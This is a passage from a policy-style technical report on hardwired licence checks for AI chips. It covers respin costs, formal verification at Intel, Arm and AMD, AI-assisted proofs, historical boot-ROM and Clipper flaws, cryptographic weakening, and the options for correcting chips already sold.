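| Profit lost on cancelled sales | $300 million | $750 million |
| **Total cost** | **$329 million** | **$826 million** |

Lost sales account for about nine-tenths of the cost in both cases. Each additional month of delay adds $150 million, nearly as much as four full mask sets, so a queue at the factory could easily cost more than the masks. The result depends heavily on how many customers cancel. The full respin would cost $76 million plus the engineers' time if all of them waited, and more than $3.8 billion if none did.

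The estimate for scrapped wafers may be too low. Nvidia's charge for Blackwell was many times larger, even though some of its chips worked and could be sold. A faulty licence check would affect every chip, so a company that started volume production before finding the mistake might have to scrap months of output. In 1994, about half of Intel's charge for the Pentium flaw was for chips it had not yet sold.

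Most projects need a respin anyway, and a company that is already changing the metal masks to correct another fault can correct the licence check at the same time for little more than the cost of the engineers' time. The full $329 million applies only if the licence check is the sole reason for the respin, or if engineers find the mistake after they have sent the other corrections to the factory. If the planned respin covers only metal layers but the licence check needs new transistors, the extra cost is about $500 million, the difference between the two columns.

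This makes early discovery valuable. Engineers would notice at once if the chip refused every genuine licence, but they might need months of deliberate attacks to find a check that fails open, and by then the corrected masks would already have been made. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring a team of outside attackers to test first silicon before the company orders its next masks.

A switch that turns off a faulty licence check would let the company avoid remaking the chip, but anyone who learned to use it could turn the check off permanently.

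The company may instead ask the regulator to let it sell the first version uncorrected. A chip whose licence check fails open still does everything its customers want, and waiting for a corrected one could cost the company $826 million. The regulator would be in a stronger position to refuse if it had decided before tape-out which faults would bar a chip from sale.

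## What formal verification can prove before manufacture

Formal verification can find some mistakes before tape-out, when correcting them does not require a respin. A licence check suits the method because the circuit is small and its rules are short. Engineers could probably prove most of a security block correct for every possible input. But a proof covers only the properties they write down. In Intel's verification of its Core i7 processor, the proofs missed five known bugs, three of them because the specification was wrong.

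### Testing some inputs and proving all of them

No simulation can try every input. A single instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2<sup>160</sup> possible inputs, according to *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009). Intel's simulation of the whole chip ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. All of Intel's simulation before manufacture added up to no more than a few minutes of running time on one finished chip.

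A proof uses symbols instead of particular inputs, as algebra does. Multiplying out the brackets shows that (x + 1)<sup>2</sup> equals x<sup>2</sup> + 2x + 1 for every number, without trying each one. Symbolic simulation applies the same idea to circuits. For example, a switch might output b when a is 1 and c when a is 0. Ordinary simulation needs eight runs to cover every combination of the three inputs. Symbolic simulation runs the switch once, with letters in place of bits, and produces a formula that covers all eight. For a security block with a 128-bit random number, one symbolic run can replace 2<sup>128</sup> ordinary ones.

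### Model checking, equivalence checking and theorem proving

A model checker works out whether any sequence of inputs can make the RTL break a given property. If one can, the tool returns that sequence as a counterexample, which engineers can replay in simulation. The number of possible states doubles with every stored bit, so a security block that stores a 128-bit number and a 64-bit allowance has at least 2<sup>192</sup> possible states. Model checkers avoid listing states one at a time, and their methods work well for control logic but badly for multiplication. Bryant (1996) reports in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit* that the standard technique of the time became impractical for multipliers much wider than 16 bits.

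Bounded model checking takes less work and covers every sequence of inputs up to a fixed length. It would be a poor fit for a licence meter, because a check of 100 clock cycles would never reach the end of an allowance of 10<sup>15</sup>, where a mistake in the shut-off logic would appear. To cover sequences of any length, engineers need an invariant, a fact that is true after reset and that, if true in one cycle, must also be true in the next.

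An equivalence checker proves that two versions of a circuit always give the same outputs. Chip companies use it to confirm that the gates match the RTL. The proof is almost automatic when the two versions have a similar structure, but becomes difficult when they differ greatly. It does not show whether either version is correct. If Shirriff is right about the Pentium, its faulty circuit would have passed, because it matched the table Intel intended.

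In theorem proving, engineers translate the circuit and its specification into formal logic and prove step by step that the circuit meets the specification, while a program checks each step. This method can handle multiplication and designs of any size. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*, proved a processor design correct for any program, any length of run and any number of cores. The main limit has been a shortage of people with the skills to do this work. Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, preferred model checking for the processor designer Arm because it is hard to hire enough experts in theorem proving.

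### Proving the Pentium's table wrong

The Pentium's division table shows how a proof works. At each step the chip reads a digit q from the table and uses it to compute the next remainder. The property to check is that no step takes the remainder p out of its permitted range:

if −(8/3)d ≤ p ≤ (8/3)d, then −(8/3)d ≤ 4 × (p − q × d) ≤ (8/3)d

Here d is the divisor. Every division starts within the range, so if the property holds for every possible step, the range rule is an invariant, meaning the remainder can never leave the range.

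Consider the cell that the flawed Pentium read at the ninth step of Coe's division. It applies to divisors from 1.4375 up to 1.5 and remainders from 3.875 up to 4.125. (The remainder can be up to 1/4 above the cell's nominal value because the chip rounds down both of the numbers that make it up.) Since (8/3)d is less than 4 for these divisors, the range rule excludes remainders of 4 or more. Suppose p is 3.9 and d is 1.48, so that the limit is about 3.947:

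| Digit in the cell | Next p | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.76 | Yes |
| 1 | 9.68 | No |
| 0 | 15.6 | No |

One pair of numbers is enough to show that 0 is wrong, but a proof that 2 is right must cover every permitted remainder and divisor in the cell. Substituting q = 2 into the property gives that proof. The upper limit simplifies to p ≤ (8/3)d, which is the starting assumption. The lower limit simplifies to p ≥ (4/3)d, which is true because p is at least 3.875 and (4/3)d is less than 2. With 0, the next p is always at least 15.5, so every permitted pair is a counterexample.

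Bryant checked the whole table and the arithmetic circuit around it, about 1,100 gates in all. The check took 10 minutes on a workstation of the time. It succeeded with the correct table and failed when Bryant changed the five faulty cells from 2 to 0. Bryant estimated that the work would take about one person-month and cost no more than $20,000.

The range rule requires the right digit wherever a permitted remainder could fall, so this method, unlike the tests that Pratt criticised, does not depend on which cells engineers believe the chip can reach. The rule would probably also have flagged the 11 empty cells that Shirriff found to be harmless. That false alarm would have mattered little to Intel, because filling those cells with 2 does no damage.

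Bryant had the advantage of knowing where the mistake was. The check covered only one step of the division, and it tested the property with a second circuit of about 4,300 gates, which Bryant had no reliable way to verify. Still, a routine check of this kind would have been useful well beyond Intel. Coe noticed that a table in a standard textbook on computer architecture contained the same basic mistake.

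### Properties for a licence check

A security block of the kind that Petrie proposes would need at least these properties:

- **No operation without a licence.** Since power-on, the block has never allowed more operations than its accepted licences granted, and it accepts a licence only if the signature is valid for its current number.
- **No reuse.** After accepting a licence, the block replaces its number before it can accept another.
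- **No lockout.** If the owner submits a valid licence for the current number, the allowance rises by the amount granted within a fixed number of clock cycles.

A block that never accepted anything would satisfy the rules against unlicensed operation and reuse, so the rule against lockout is essential. That rule needs a fixed time limit, because otherwise a block that eventually responded would pass however long it took.

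Engineers can write such rules in a few lines each. Reid and colleagues give a property requiring that when an addition instruction finishes, the destination register holds the sum of the two inputs. A rule for a licence check has the same form, with a triggering event and a required result.

These properties would catch several of the mistakes that could otherwise force a respin. If the block kept its old number, the model checker would return a counterexample in which the owner submits one licence twice. If the meter were one bit too narrow, it would find a licence large enough to make the allowance wrap round to a smaller value. A wrong bit in the stored public key is harder to catch. If engineers copy the key for the property from the block's own ROM, the property will contain the same error as the circuit and the check will pass. The engineers would have to use the regulator's copy of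 the key instead.

Signature checking usually involves arithmetic on very large numbers, which model checkers handle badly. Engineers could use theorem proving for the arithmetic and model checking for the control logic around it. Arm divides the work similarly for floating-point units, which handle numbers with fractions. Its model checker can treat a unit's output as given and check only the surrounding logic, while engineers verify the unit separately. Proving both the arithmetic and the control logic of a signature checker correct would not show that signatures are impossible to forge. That depends on the mathematics of the signature scheme, which cryptographers assume is hard to break but have not proved to be.

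### What Intel, Arm and AMD have achieved

Intel has concentrated on proving its arithmetic circuits correct since the Pentium flaw, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). The first floating-point effort, on the Pentium Pro, was a one-off research project. By the time of the Core i7, Intel trusted the method enough to drop most simulation of the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out computations. The cluster handles more than 2,700 distinct microinstructions, the individual steps of microcode.

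The project took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at any one time. This was slightly more than a typical testing team. It works out at less than two working days per microinstruction, although the team reused a lot of material from earlier projects. Kaivola and colleagues list the five bugs that the proofs missed:

| Bug | Where it surfaced | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
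| The chip signalled an event wrongly when storing negative infinity | First silicon | The specification did not say what should happen |
| Two threads sent a setting at the same time and one value was lost | First silicon | Engineers had not yet verified that logic |
| Some memory accesses produced the wrong type of fault | First silicon | The circuit followed its protocol, but the protocol was wrong |
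| Some very small results wrongly raised a flag | Full-chip simulation | The RTL and the specification came from an earlier project, and both lacked an intended change |
| Reading certain constants corrupted the next comparison | Full-chip simulation | Engineers had not yet verified that logic |

The cluster had three bugs in first silicon, the fewest of any cluster in the chip. None of the five got past a finished proof of the right property. This is encouraging for a security block, which has far fewer functions to specify. But the drafters of a licence rule could also make mistakes like the wrong protocol and the missed change, and more proof work on the circuit would not reveal them.

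Arm has applied proofs to whole processors. Reid and colleagues translated Arm's official manuals into a form that a model checker could use, then compared the result of each instruction with the manual. They found bugs in all eight processors they examined. One bug, in which an instruction took its input from the wrong place, appeared only after at least five particular instructions in sequence. The tool found it in two minutes using about a dozen properties. Each of the five full-scale projects needed 1,000 to 4,600 lines of supporting code. The checks covered only a limited number of steps and left out the inner workings of the floating-point units and the memory system.

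Proofs have also exposed the risk of deadlock, in which parts of a circuit wait for each other forever. *Formal Verification of Macro-op Cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and its Successor CPU* describes one such risk, which Arm changed the hardware to avoid. Of the bugs Arm's engineers found through formal verification, they found 78 percent while the RTL was still new and 12 percent in the last three months of the work.

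AMD has used the theorem prover ACL2 to verify its floating-point circuits and mostly model checkers for memory-related logic, according to Sumners's *Formal Verif. At AMD.. then and now.. ACL2 or not*. An early proof, described in Russinoff's *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5*, led AMD to change the K5 processor's square root microcode. AMD later built a translator from RTL to ACL2 and used it on the floating-point units of a series of processors. In *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider*, Russinoff proved that a divider using the Pentium's division method is correct from the algorithm down to the RTL.

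These companies chose functions with exact specifications, such as the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. Most of a licence check would be just as easy to specify. Many projects still don't use such proofs. SemiWiki reports that in the 2022 Siemens survey, engineers used formal property checking in 35 percent of designs.

### How a block with a correct proof can still fail

Missing properties are the hardest problem because a proof doesn't reveal them. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) notes that Intel had been formally verifying its execution clusters for two decades. After the Spectre and Meltdown weaknesses became public, Bar Kama and Kaivola used the same techniques to check one of these clusters for data leaks, and found potential leaks that nobody had known about. The earlier proofs had established that the circuits computed the right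 answers, which doesn't rule out leaks.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about the circuit's surroundings. Engineers might assume, for example, that factory test mode is off. Test wiring usually lets the factory set stored bits directly, so an owner who managed to turn on test mode might be able to write any allowance into the meter. Intel turned its assumptions into automatic checks and ran them while simulating the whole chip, which led to many corrections. But these simulations mostly represent ordinary use, whereas an attacker would look for an assumption to break.

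YosysHQ's *Examples of bugs found by RISC-V Formal* describes a processor that could be reset in the middle of a division. With certain timing, the first division after the reset returned the answer to the interrupted one. In a security block, the equivalent would be a signature check that began before a reset and approved a different licence afterwards. The sample property from Arm is switched off during reset, so engineers would have to write separate properties for what survives a reset.

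Chips save power by stopping the clock to idle parts, which complicates verification. If the meter's clock stopped while the logic the meter controls kept running, the owner would get unmetered operations. Kaivola and colleagues needed an invariant with about 800 parts for the Core i7, largely because of this kind of power saving. *Formal Verification of an Iterative Low-Power x86 Floating-Point Multiplier with Redundant Feedback* (Seidel, 2011) includes the clock controls in a proof of an AMD multiplier. However, a proof about logic gates assumes that the gates work correctly, so it gives no protection against an attacker who disturbs the power supply to make them malfunction.

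Formal verification can only partly cover random number generators, for a similar reason. A model checker can show that a block loads a new number after each licence, but not that the number is unpredictable, because that depends on physical noise. A generator that returned zero every time would satisfy the rule against reuse as written. Requiring each number to differ from the previous one would catch this fault, but not a generator that alternated between two values. Petrie's alternative block uses a counter, so a model checker can prove the stronger property that the number always increases. That proof would still assume that the antifuses recording the count work properly.

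A proof applies only to the version of the design that engineers checked. The Intel team reran some of its proofs every night and all of them every week. *Robustness of formal verification of x86 microprocessors* (Slobodova, Swords and colleagues, 2021) reports that the processor company Centaur had to keep proofs working for months or even years as designs changed. A respin also changes the design, so if engineers use spare gates to correct another fault near a security block, they need to repeat the block's proof or show that the new circuit is equivalent to the old one.

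Siemens EDA suggests that the hardest failures now arise where separately verified blocks meet, and that nobody may have stated the relevant requirement before first silicon exposes the problem. An unguarded data path in Petrie's design would be such a failure.

Earlier verification does not guarantee that a core is free of bugs either. *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors*, from Axiomise, reports bugs in cores that others had already verified and sent for manufacture. Some of the cores failed to carry out instructions required by RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use. Axiomise sells verification services, so it has an interest in finding such bugs. The earlier verification may also have been only extensive testing. Proofs covering every sequence of inputs are more realistic for small cores. Melham (2024), in *End to End Formal Verification of the CHERIoT-ibex Processor*,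 aimed for full proofs of a small microcontroller instead of bounded checks.

### How far AI lowers the cost

AI systems can now write most of the proofs for a processor. Lee and Kang wrote the initial specifications themselves and had agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI write most of the proofs. One agent found a mistake in a specification and proposed the right fix. Lee and Kang had to step in when an agent modelled certain memory operations in the wrong order. Their proof treats memory as an abstract component and leaves out the caches.

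*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how Hickey, an expert in formal methods working alone with AI agents, took a small RISC-V processor from an empty project to tape-out in five weeks. No human reviewed the proofs or wrote any RTL. But the proofs did not cover the whole chip. In the first version Hickey submitted, 288 of the 902 one-bit memories (32 percent) came from designs with machine-checked proofs. The other 614 were in RTL that the agents had written in the ordinary way. Hickey does not expect the finished chips until May 2027.

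Other projects automate particular parts of the work. Kaivola and colleagues called the search for invariants "something of a black art". In *CIll* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote helper invariants for three small processor cores to strengthen a model checker's proofs. *Rtl2lean* (2026) translates RTL into the proof language Lean and uses AI to suggest intermediate steps. In *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, Tran (2026) used free tools to repair and prove a small arithmetic circuit. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) describes AI repairs that span several lines of code in a more complex processor.

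An AI's mistakes in a proof do little harm, because a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects any that are false. Mistakes in properties are more dangerous. *AssertLLM2* (2026) warns that existing tests of AI-written properties show whether a property is provable, but not whether it constrains anything relevant. For instance, an AI might write the property that the allowance is never negative. If the meter cannot represent negative numbers, this is true of every possible design, so proving it would not reveal any design mistakes.

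AI-written bug reports also need checking. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reported 51 security findings, of which 19 were real vulnerabilities, 14 were warnings and 18 were hallucinations. Another system repaired all 25 errors in logical expressions that researchers had planted in an open-source security chip, but none of the five wrong constants, because the correct values were not in the specification. A wrong public key would be the same kind of error as those constants. Current models are probably better than many in the survey, some of which date back to GPT-4, but even a perfect model could not recover a value it was never given.

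AI would probably save little money on the proof of one security block. At about 10,000 gates, the block would be roughly nine times as large as the circuit that Bryant checked in a month. If effort grew in proportion to size, the proof would take nine person-months. At $300,000 per person-year, it would cost $225,000, about 0.6 percent of the price of a $40 million mask set. A company could therefore afford to prove the block even without AI.

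AI would help more with the work around the block. It could repair proofs after each late design change and make it practical to verify several kinds of block, as Petrie's mixed design would require. It might also help show that every data path passes through a block, a much larger task because it involves the whole chip. People who understand both the rule and the circuit would still have to decide which properties the law requires.

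### Evidence that would settle the question

Most of the published results concern arithmetic units and processor cores, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for small licence checks. Planting mistakes in a security block would be a quick, inexpensive way to test how well verification catches them. One team would write the properties for the block, and another team, which had not seen those properties, would make hundreds of changes to its RTL. The teams would then measure the share of harmful changes of each type that the properties caught. A low score for reset or power-saving mistakes, for example, would show engineers where to add properties before tape-out.

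Planted mistakes cannot reveal problems that neither team has thought of. To find those, researchers would need to track small circuits with completed proofs once they are manufactured, and pay outsiders to attack them. The circuits would need to be different designs, because a thousand copies of one block count as a single test. Companies could start with the signature checkers and usage counters they already sell.

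If attackers found no design mistake in 60 such circuits, the failure rate would probably be below 5 percent, since a higher rate would give that result less than one time in 20. Showing a rate below 1 percent would take about 300 circuits. The cause of each failure should also be recorded. If most failures came from missing properties, regulators could publish the property list for a licence check before tape-out and invite outsiders to find what it lacked. If most came from power supplies or random number generators, a longer list would not help, and the designers would have to change the circuit.

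## The record of security functions fixed in hardware

Outsiders have been attacking small, fixed security functions for more than 30 years. These functions resemble a licence check more closely than a whole processor does, because they are designed to refuse something and people deliberately search them for mistakes. In the best-known failures, the maker could correct later chips but could do little about those already sold.

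### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed an encryption chip called Clipper, whose hardware was designed to make anyone using its cipher leave investigators a way to listen. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how this worked. Before two devices could communicate, they exchanged a 128-bit access field containing the key to the conversation, encrypted so that only the government could read it. Two agencies each held a share of the key needed to decrypt the field. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had checked the field.

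The field used 32 bits for the sending chip's serial number and 80 for the encrypted conversation key, which left 16 for a checksum. The receiving chip could not verify the other two parts, so the access rule depended entirely on the checksum. In 1994, a year after the announcement, Matt Blaze found that the checksum's 65,536 possible values were too few. A user could get the chip to accept a field that was useless to the government and still have the full protection of the cipher.

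The chip correctly rejected any field with a single bit changed and fields from earlier conversations. Comparing the circuit with its specification would not have exposed the short checksum, because the designers had chosen that length. In its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, NIST, the US standards agency, wrote that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the feature. They thought few people would take the trouble, since it could add 28 minutes to the start of a call. Each extra bit in the checksum would have doubled that time, so 16 more would have raised it to about three and a half years.

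AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the system, a telephone encryptor that cost more than $1,000. The government agreed to buy a significant quantity. Correcting the checksum would have required new chips, and if the correction had made the field longer, the new chips could not have communicated with the old ones.

Nvidia cites Clipper as a warning that back doors help hackers, but the flaw Blaze found let users get around the government's rule and did not let anyone listen to calls. The flaw may not have ended the project, which Blaze thinks would probably have failed anyway because the database of keys was an obvious target and encryption in software was becoming almost free.

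### Boot ROMs in consoles, phones and computers

A boot ROM normally checks that the next piece of software carries the manufacturer's signature before the chip runs it. A licence check does much the same with a regulator's signature. If the boot ROM fails open, the owner can run software that the manufacturer has not approved.

In April 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, a processor for tablets and games consoles. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classes it as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. The flaw was in every Nintendo Switch made until then, as well as Nvidia's Shield and Google's Pixel C, according to Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date*. Nintendo had sold nearly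 18 million Switches by the end of March 2018. SiliconANGLE (2018) quotes one of the discoverers, who explained that the factory could apply small patches to this ROM but nobody could patch it once the device had left the factory.

Cisco used the chip in some of its products and released an update that permanently disabled the recovery mode in which the flaw appeared (Cisco, 2018). Its customers had reason to install the update because they wanted the signature check to work, whereas many Switch owners wanted the check to fail so that they could run their own programs or pirated games. Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, a commercial restriction, was only partly built into the graphics chip's hardware. It also relied on firmware and driver software, and miners had got past it by 2022.

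Apple's phone chips have had several such flaws, including two in the generations since the A5 of 2011. In September 2019 a programmer using the name axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROMs of the A5 to A11 chips. It exploited a mistake in how the ROM managed memory while receiving data over USB. The Register's *Love jailbreaks?* (2019) relays the programmer's estimate that hundreds of millions of devices had the flaw. According to *Unfixable iOS Vulnerability Affects 7 Generations of Devices*, axi0mX found it by studying a patch that Apple had released in 2018. The patch corrected the mistake in boot software that Apple could update, but Apple could not correct the copy in ROM. Newer chips were safe, but iMore's *Checkm8, the iPhone 4s to iPhone X bootrom exploit, explained* lists two products with the older A10 chip that were still current, including a new iPad.

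The A12 and A13 chips withstood checkm8, but on 18 June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published a different attack on both, called usbliter8. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) traces the flaw to a bug in the USB circuit, which Gizchina's *Apple's Newest Unpatchable Exploit Hits iPhone XR to iPhone 11* (2026) identifies as a controller from Synopsys. The attack fails on the A11 because its USB software compensates for the bug, and on the A14 and later chips because their boot ROMs set up memory protection correctly. Petrie expects chip companies to add security blocks to their designs the same way they add other ready-made circuits. In the A12, a bug in a ready-made circuit became serious because the code around it failed to contain it.

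Paradigm Shift told Apple before publishing, but Apple could not change the ROM. An extra defence in the A13 made the attack much harder but did not prevent it. TechRepublic's *New Apple Exploit Exposes Millions of iPhones Worldwide, No Software Fix Available* (2026) gives the number of affected devices as "millions", which is probably far too low, because every iPhone model Apple introduced over a two-year period used one of these chips.

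Intel's management engine is a small processor that starts before the main one, checks firmware for other parts of the computer and guards secret keys. Intel (2020) explains that the circuit protecting the engine's memory was off after every reset and that the boot ROM took several hundred microseconds to turn it on. A partner reported the flaw, and Intel published an advisory in May 2019. The security firm Positive Technologies later found the flaw independently and reported that it affected most Intel chipsets of the previous five years, according to SecurityWeek.

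Intel designed newer chips to start with the protection switched on. It could not patch the ROM in older chips, so it issued firmware that blocked the known routes to the exposed memory, and later had to block another route on some systems. An owner could undo these measures by reinstalling old firmware. Only four of the eight chipset families that Intel lists had a hardware defence against this, and in three of them the computer maker had to enable it during manufacture.

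One of the functions at risk was copy protection for films, which restricts the owner as a licence check does. Intel warned that film suppliers might stop trusting an affected computer, "with no recovery", and send it only lower-quality video. The suppliers had this leverage because the owner still needed their video, but a regulator would have none over the owner of a chip that had stopped needing licences.

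The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) points out that the attack requires physical possession of the device, as do attacks using the Tegra flaw and checkm8. This requirement is reassuring for people who fear a remote attack on their phone, but it doesn't help a regulator, because the person trying to defeat a licence check already has the chip.

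### How long the flaws stayed hidden

| Function | First on sale | Flaw made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper's access rule | 1993 | 1994 | About 1 year |
| Tegra X1 boot ROM | 2015 | April 2018 | About 3 years |
| Intel management engine | About 2015 | May 2019 | About 4 years |
| Apple A5 to A11 boot ROM | 2011 | September 2019 | About 8 years |
| Apple A12 and A13 boot ROM | September 2018 | June 2026 | Almost 8 years |
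| Raspberry Pi RP2350 boot ROM | August 2024 | January 2025 | About 5 months |

The two shortest delays followed invitations to examine the hardware. The National Security Agency (NSA), which designed Clipper's cipher, gave Blaze a sample of a related device and agreed that he could publish his findings. Raspberry Pi offered a prize for breaking the RP2350 when it launched the chip, and announced the winning attacks five months later. It then corrected the boot ROM in the A4 stepping. A company can evidently find mistakes sooner, before it has sold many chips, by inviting outsiders to look for them.

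The other delays overstate how long the flaws stayed secret. Apple knew of the checkm8 mistake by mid-2018, and others may have found any of these flaws earlier and said nothing.

Four of the six flaws became public within five years of the first sale, the period for which Petrie assumes a chip needs licences. The table includes only functions that failed, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance that a licence check would fail in that time.

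### The functions that have held

News coverage makes boot ROM failures look more common than they are, because boot ROMs that work for ten years go unreported. Popular consoles and phones also attract more attackers than most devices, so their flaws are more likely to be found.

Counting every chip in one company's series reduces the first problem. Apple's nine generations from the A5 to the A13 all have a publicly known boot ROM flaw that Apple cannot correct, while the six from the A14 to the A19 appear to have none. The nine failures come from only two separate mistakes, because Apple reused its boot code and circuits. The newer chips have also had less time to fail. Both known flaws took about eight years to surface, so a count made in 2025 would have listed the A12 and A13 as successes. The A14 went on sale in late 2020.

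The risk for a security block is probably lower than Apple's record suggests. Both of the flaws counted here, like the Tegra flaw, arose in receiving data over USB, which involves messages of varying length and a lot of code. A block made only of gates could accept licences of one fixed length and would need no USB controller. But it would be just as open to the other two kinds of mistake: making a number too short, as in Clipper, and leaving a protection off after a reset, as Intel did.

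Some parts of the failed systems have also remained secure. Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, kept calls private despite the broken access rule. The NSA published the cipher in 1998, and cryptographers have not since published a practical attack that exploits a weakness in the full version's design. Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, is not directly vulnerable to usbliter8, although MacRumors reports that the broken boot ROM gives attackers more ways to try to attack it.

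OpenTitan could eventually provide better evidence. It is an open-source design for a root of trust, the component a device relies on to check its software. Google and its partners announced the project in 2019, tested engineering samples, and began manufacturing production chips in early 2025. Because the RTL, the tests and many of the bug reports are public, outsiders can see how much work went into the parts that did not fail. Manufacturers rarely publish this information for their own boot ROMs. But the chips have been in production for less than two years, which is shorter than most of the delays in the table, so even a perfect record so far would be weak evidence about the next five years.

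### When correct cryptography weakens

Skipjack's design has held up, but its 80-bit key is now too short. The usual minimum today is equivalent to a 128-bit key, which has about 280 trillion times as many possible values. Computers became faster while the chip stayed the same, so a Clipper telephone would now offer weak protection even if every gate in it were correct.

A signature check can weaken much more suddenly. It relies on a mathematical problem that makes it impractical to work out the private key from the public one. If somebody finds an easy way to solve that problem, they can sign licences just as the regulator does, and every block using that key would fail open at once. The manufacturer would have no erratum to publish, because the circuit would still match its specification and its proofs would still be valid.

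On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and referred to discoveries by AI companies. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found flaws in cryptography now used online. The flaws are mathematical, so they affect correct implementations too. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said that the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

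Petrie's main block uses ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. There is some reason to suspect that ECDSA is weaker, though the companies' statement does not establish this. The NSA told operators to look for several older schemes, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Its list covers P-256, a widely used smaller curve, but not RSA, an older method based on multiplying large primes. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA already recommended P-384 and RSA and would probably have issued the same list even without a new attack.

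Browser makers have since given Valsorda's reading more support. According to Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, Chrome will stop trusting P-256 for the certificates that vouch for other certificates, but will continue to accept 2,048-bit RSA in those certificates. Standard estimates had rated P-256 as stronger, and the NSA's older guidance cannot explain the reversal. Steven Bellovin also concludes, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), that some elliptic curves are no longer strong enough while others are acceptable. However, Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are at risk.

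Petrie does not specify a curve for the main block. If a company built it with a 256-bit curve, the block might already be unsafe. P-384 looks safer for now, but the circuit would need more gates.

Hardware often cannot switch to another cryptographic scheme as software can. gHale (2026) reports in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the NSA warned that hardware roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible to update". Garrett gives the example of TPMs, small chips that store keys in computers. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. Their owners can at least switch between the two, though RSA signing is much slower.

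Using two signature schemes in a licence check helps only if the chip requires both signatures. If either is enough, an attacker needs to break only the weaker scheme. Petrie's proposal to mix several kinds of block has the same effect as requiring both signatures if the chip needs every kind of block to work.

Choosing a post-quantum scheme does not remove the risk, because these schemes are newer and researchers are now also using AI to test them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Experts had studied HAWK for more than two years, and Claude found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to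 quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that a separate Anthropic result this winter left the company "somewhat less confident" in the long-term security of two finished standards, although the result does not break them in practice. OpenTitan's boot ROM can avoid the mathematics behind both elliptic curves and the schemes that Anthropic weakened by using a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly.

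Otto reports that the US government has moved its deadline for completing the change to post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030. A security block designed today that entered service in 2028 would need licences until 2033. If the block supported only ECDSA signatures, a federal regulator would still be using them to sign licences three years after the deadline.

Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage if an attack remained expensive. Suppose working out one private key costs $10 million. If a million chips share the key, the attack costs $10 a chip. If each key covers only 10,000 chips, it costs $1,000 a chip, which is still little compared with the price of an AI chip. Since Petrie's design stores the key in mask ROM, every new batch key would require at least one new mask.

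## What it costs to correct chips already sold

A manufacturer that finds a mistake in chips it has sold can tolerate it, work around it, switch off the faulty feature, exchange the chips, or wait for their owners to retire them. Intel and AMD have tried most of these options, at costs from almost nothing to $700 million. A hardwired licence check rules out the cheapest of these options. Exchanging one year's output of Nvidia's AI chips would cost roughly $63 billion and take up about five months of production.

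### What remains when nobody can switch the feature off

| Option | Ordinary feature | Licence check that fails locked | Licence check that fails open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | Common for minor errata | Only if the chip rarely locks, or soon unlocks | Possible, but the rule no longer binds |
| Work around | Firmware, microcode or software | Only from outside the circuit | Only from outside, and only if owners cooperate |
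| Switch off | Microcode or a setting | Impossible by design | Impossible, and would not restore the rule |
| Exchange | Possible, at a cost | Owners want it | Many owners avoid it |
| Wait for retirement | Cheap | The chips are already useless | Unlicensed use continues for years |

A regulator could work around the mistake without changing the chip by changing the licences, for example by issuing smaller ones that don't overflow a narrow meter. Another option is to change the software that runs on the chip. Narayanasamy and colleagues describe how Digital Equipment Corporation kept its programs from using certain instruction sequences that triggered errors. Digital could do this because it controlled both the operating system and the tools that built the programs. Nvidia supplies most of the programming tools for its own chips, so it might be able to do the same if some sequence made a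 licence check lock the chip. If the sequence unlocked the chip instead, the owner could keep using the old tools to produce it.

### Mistakes that Intel and AMD avoided without new chips

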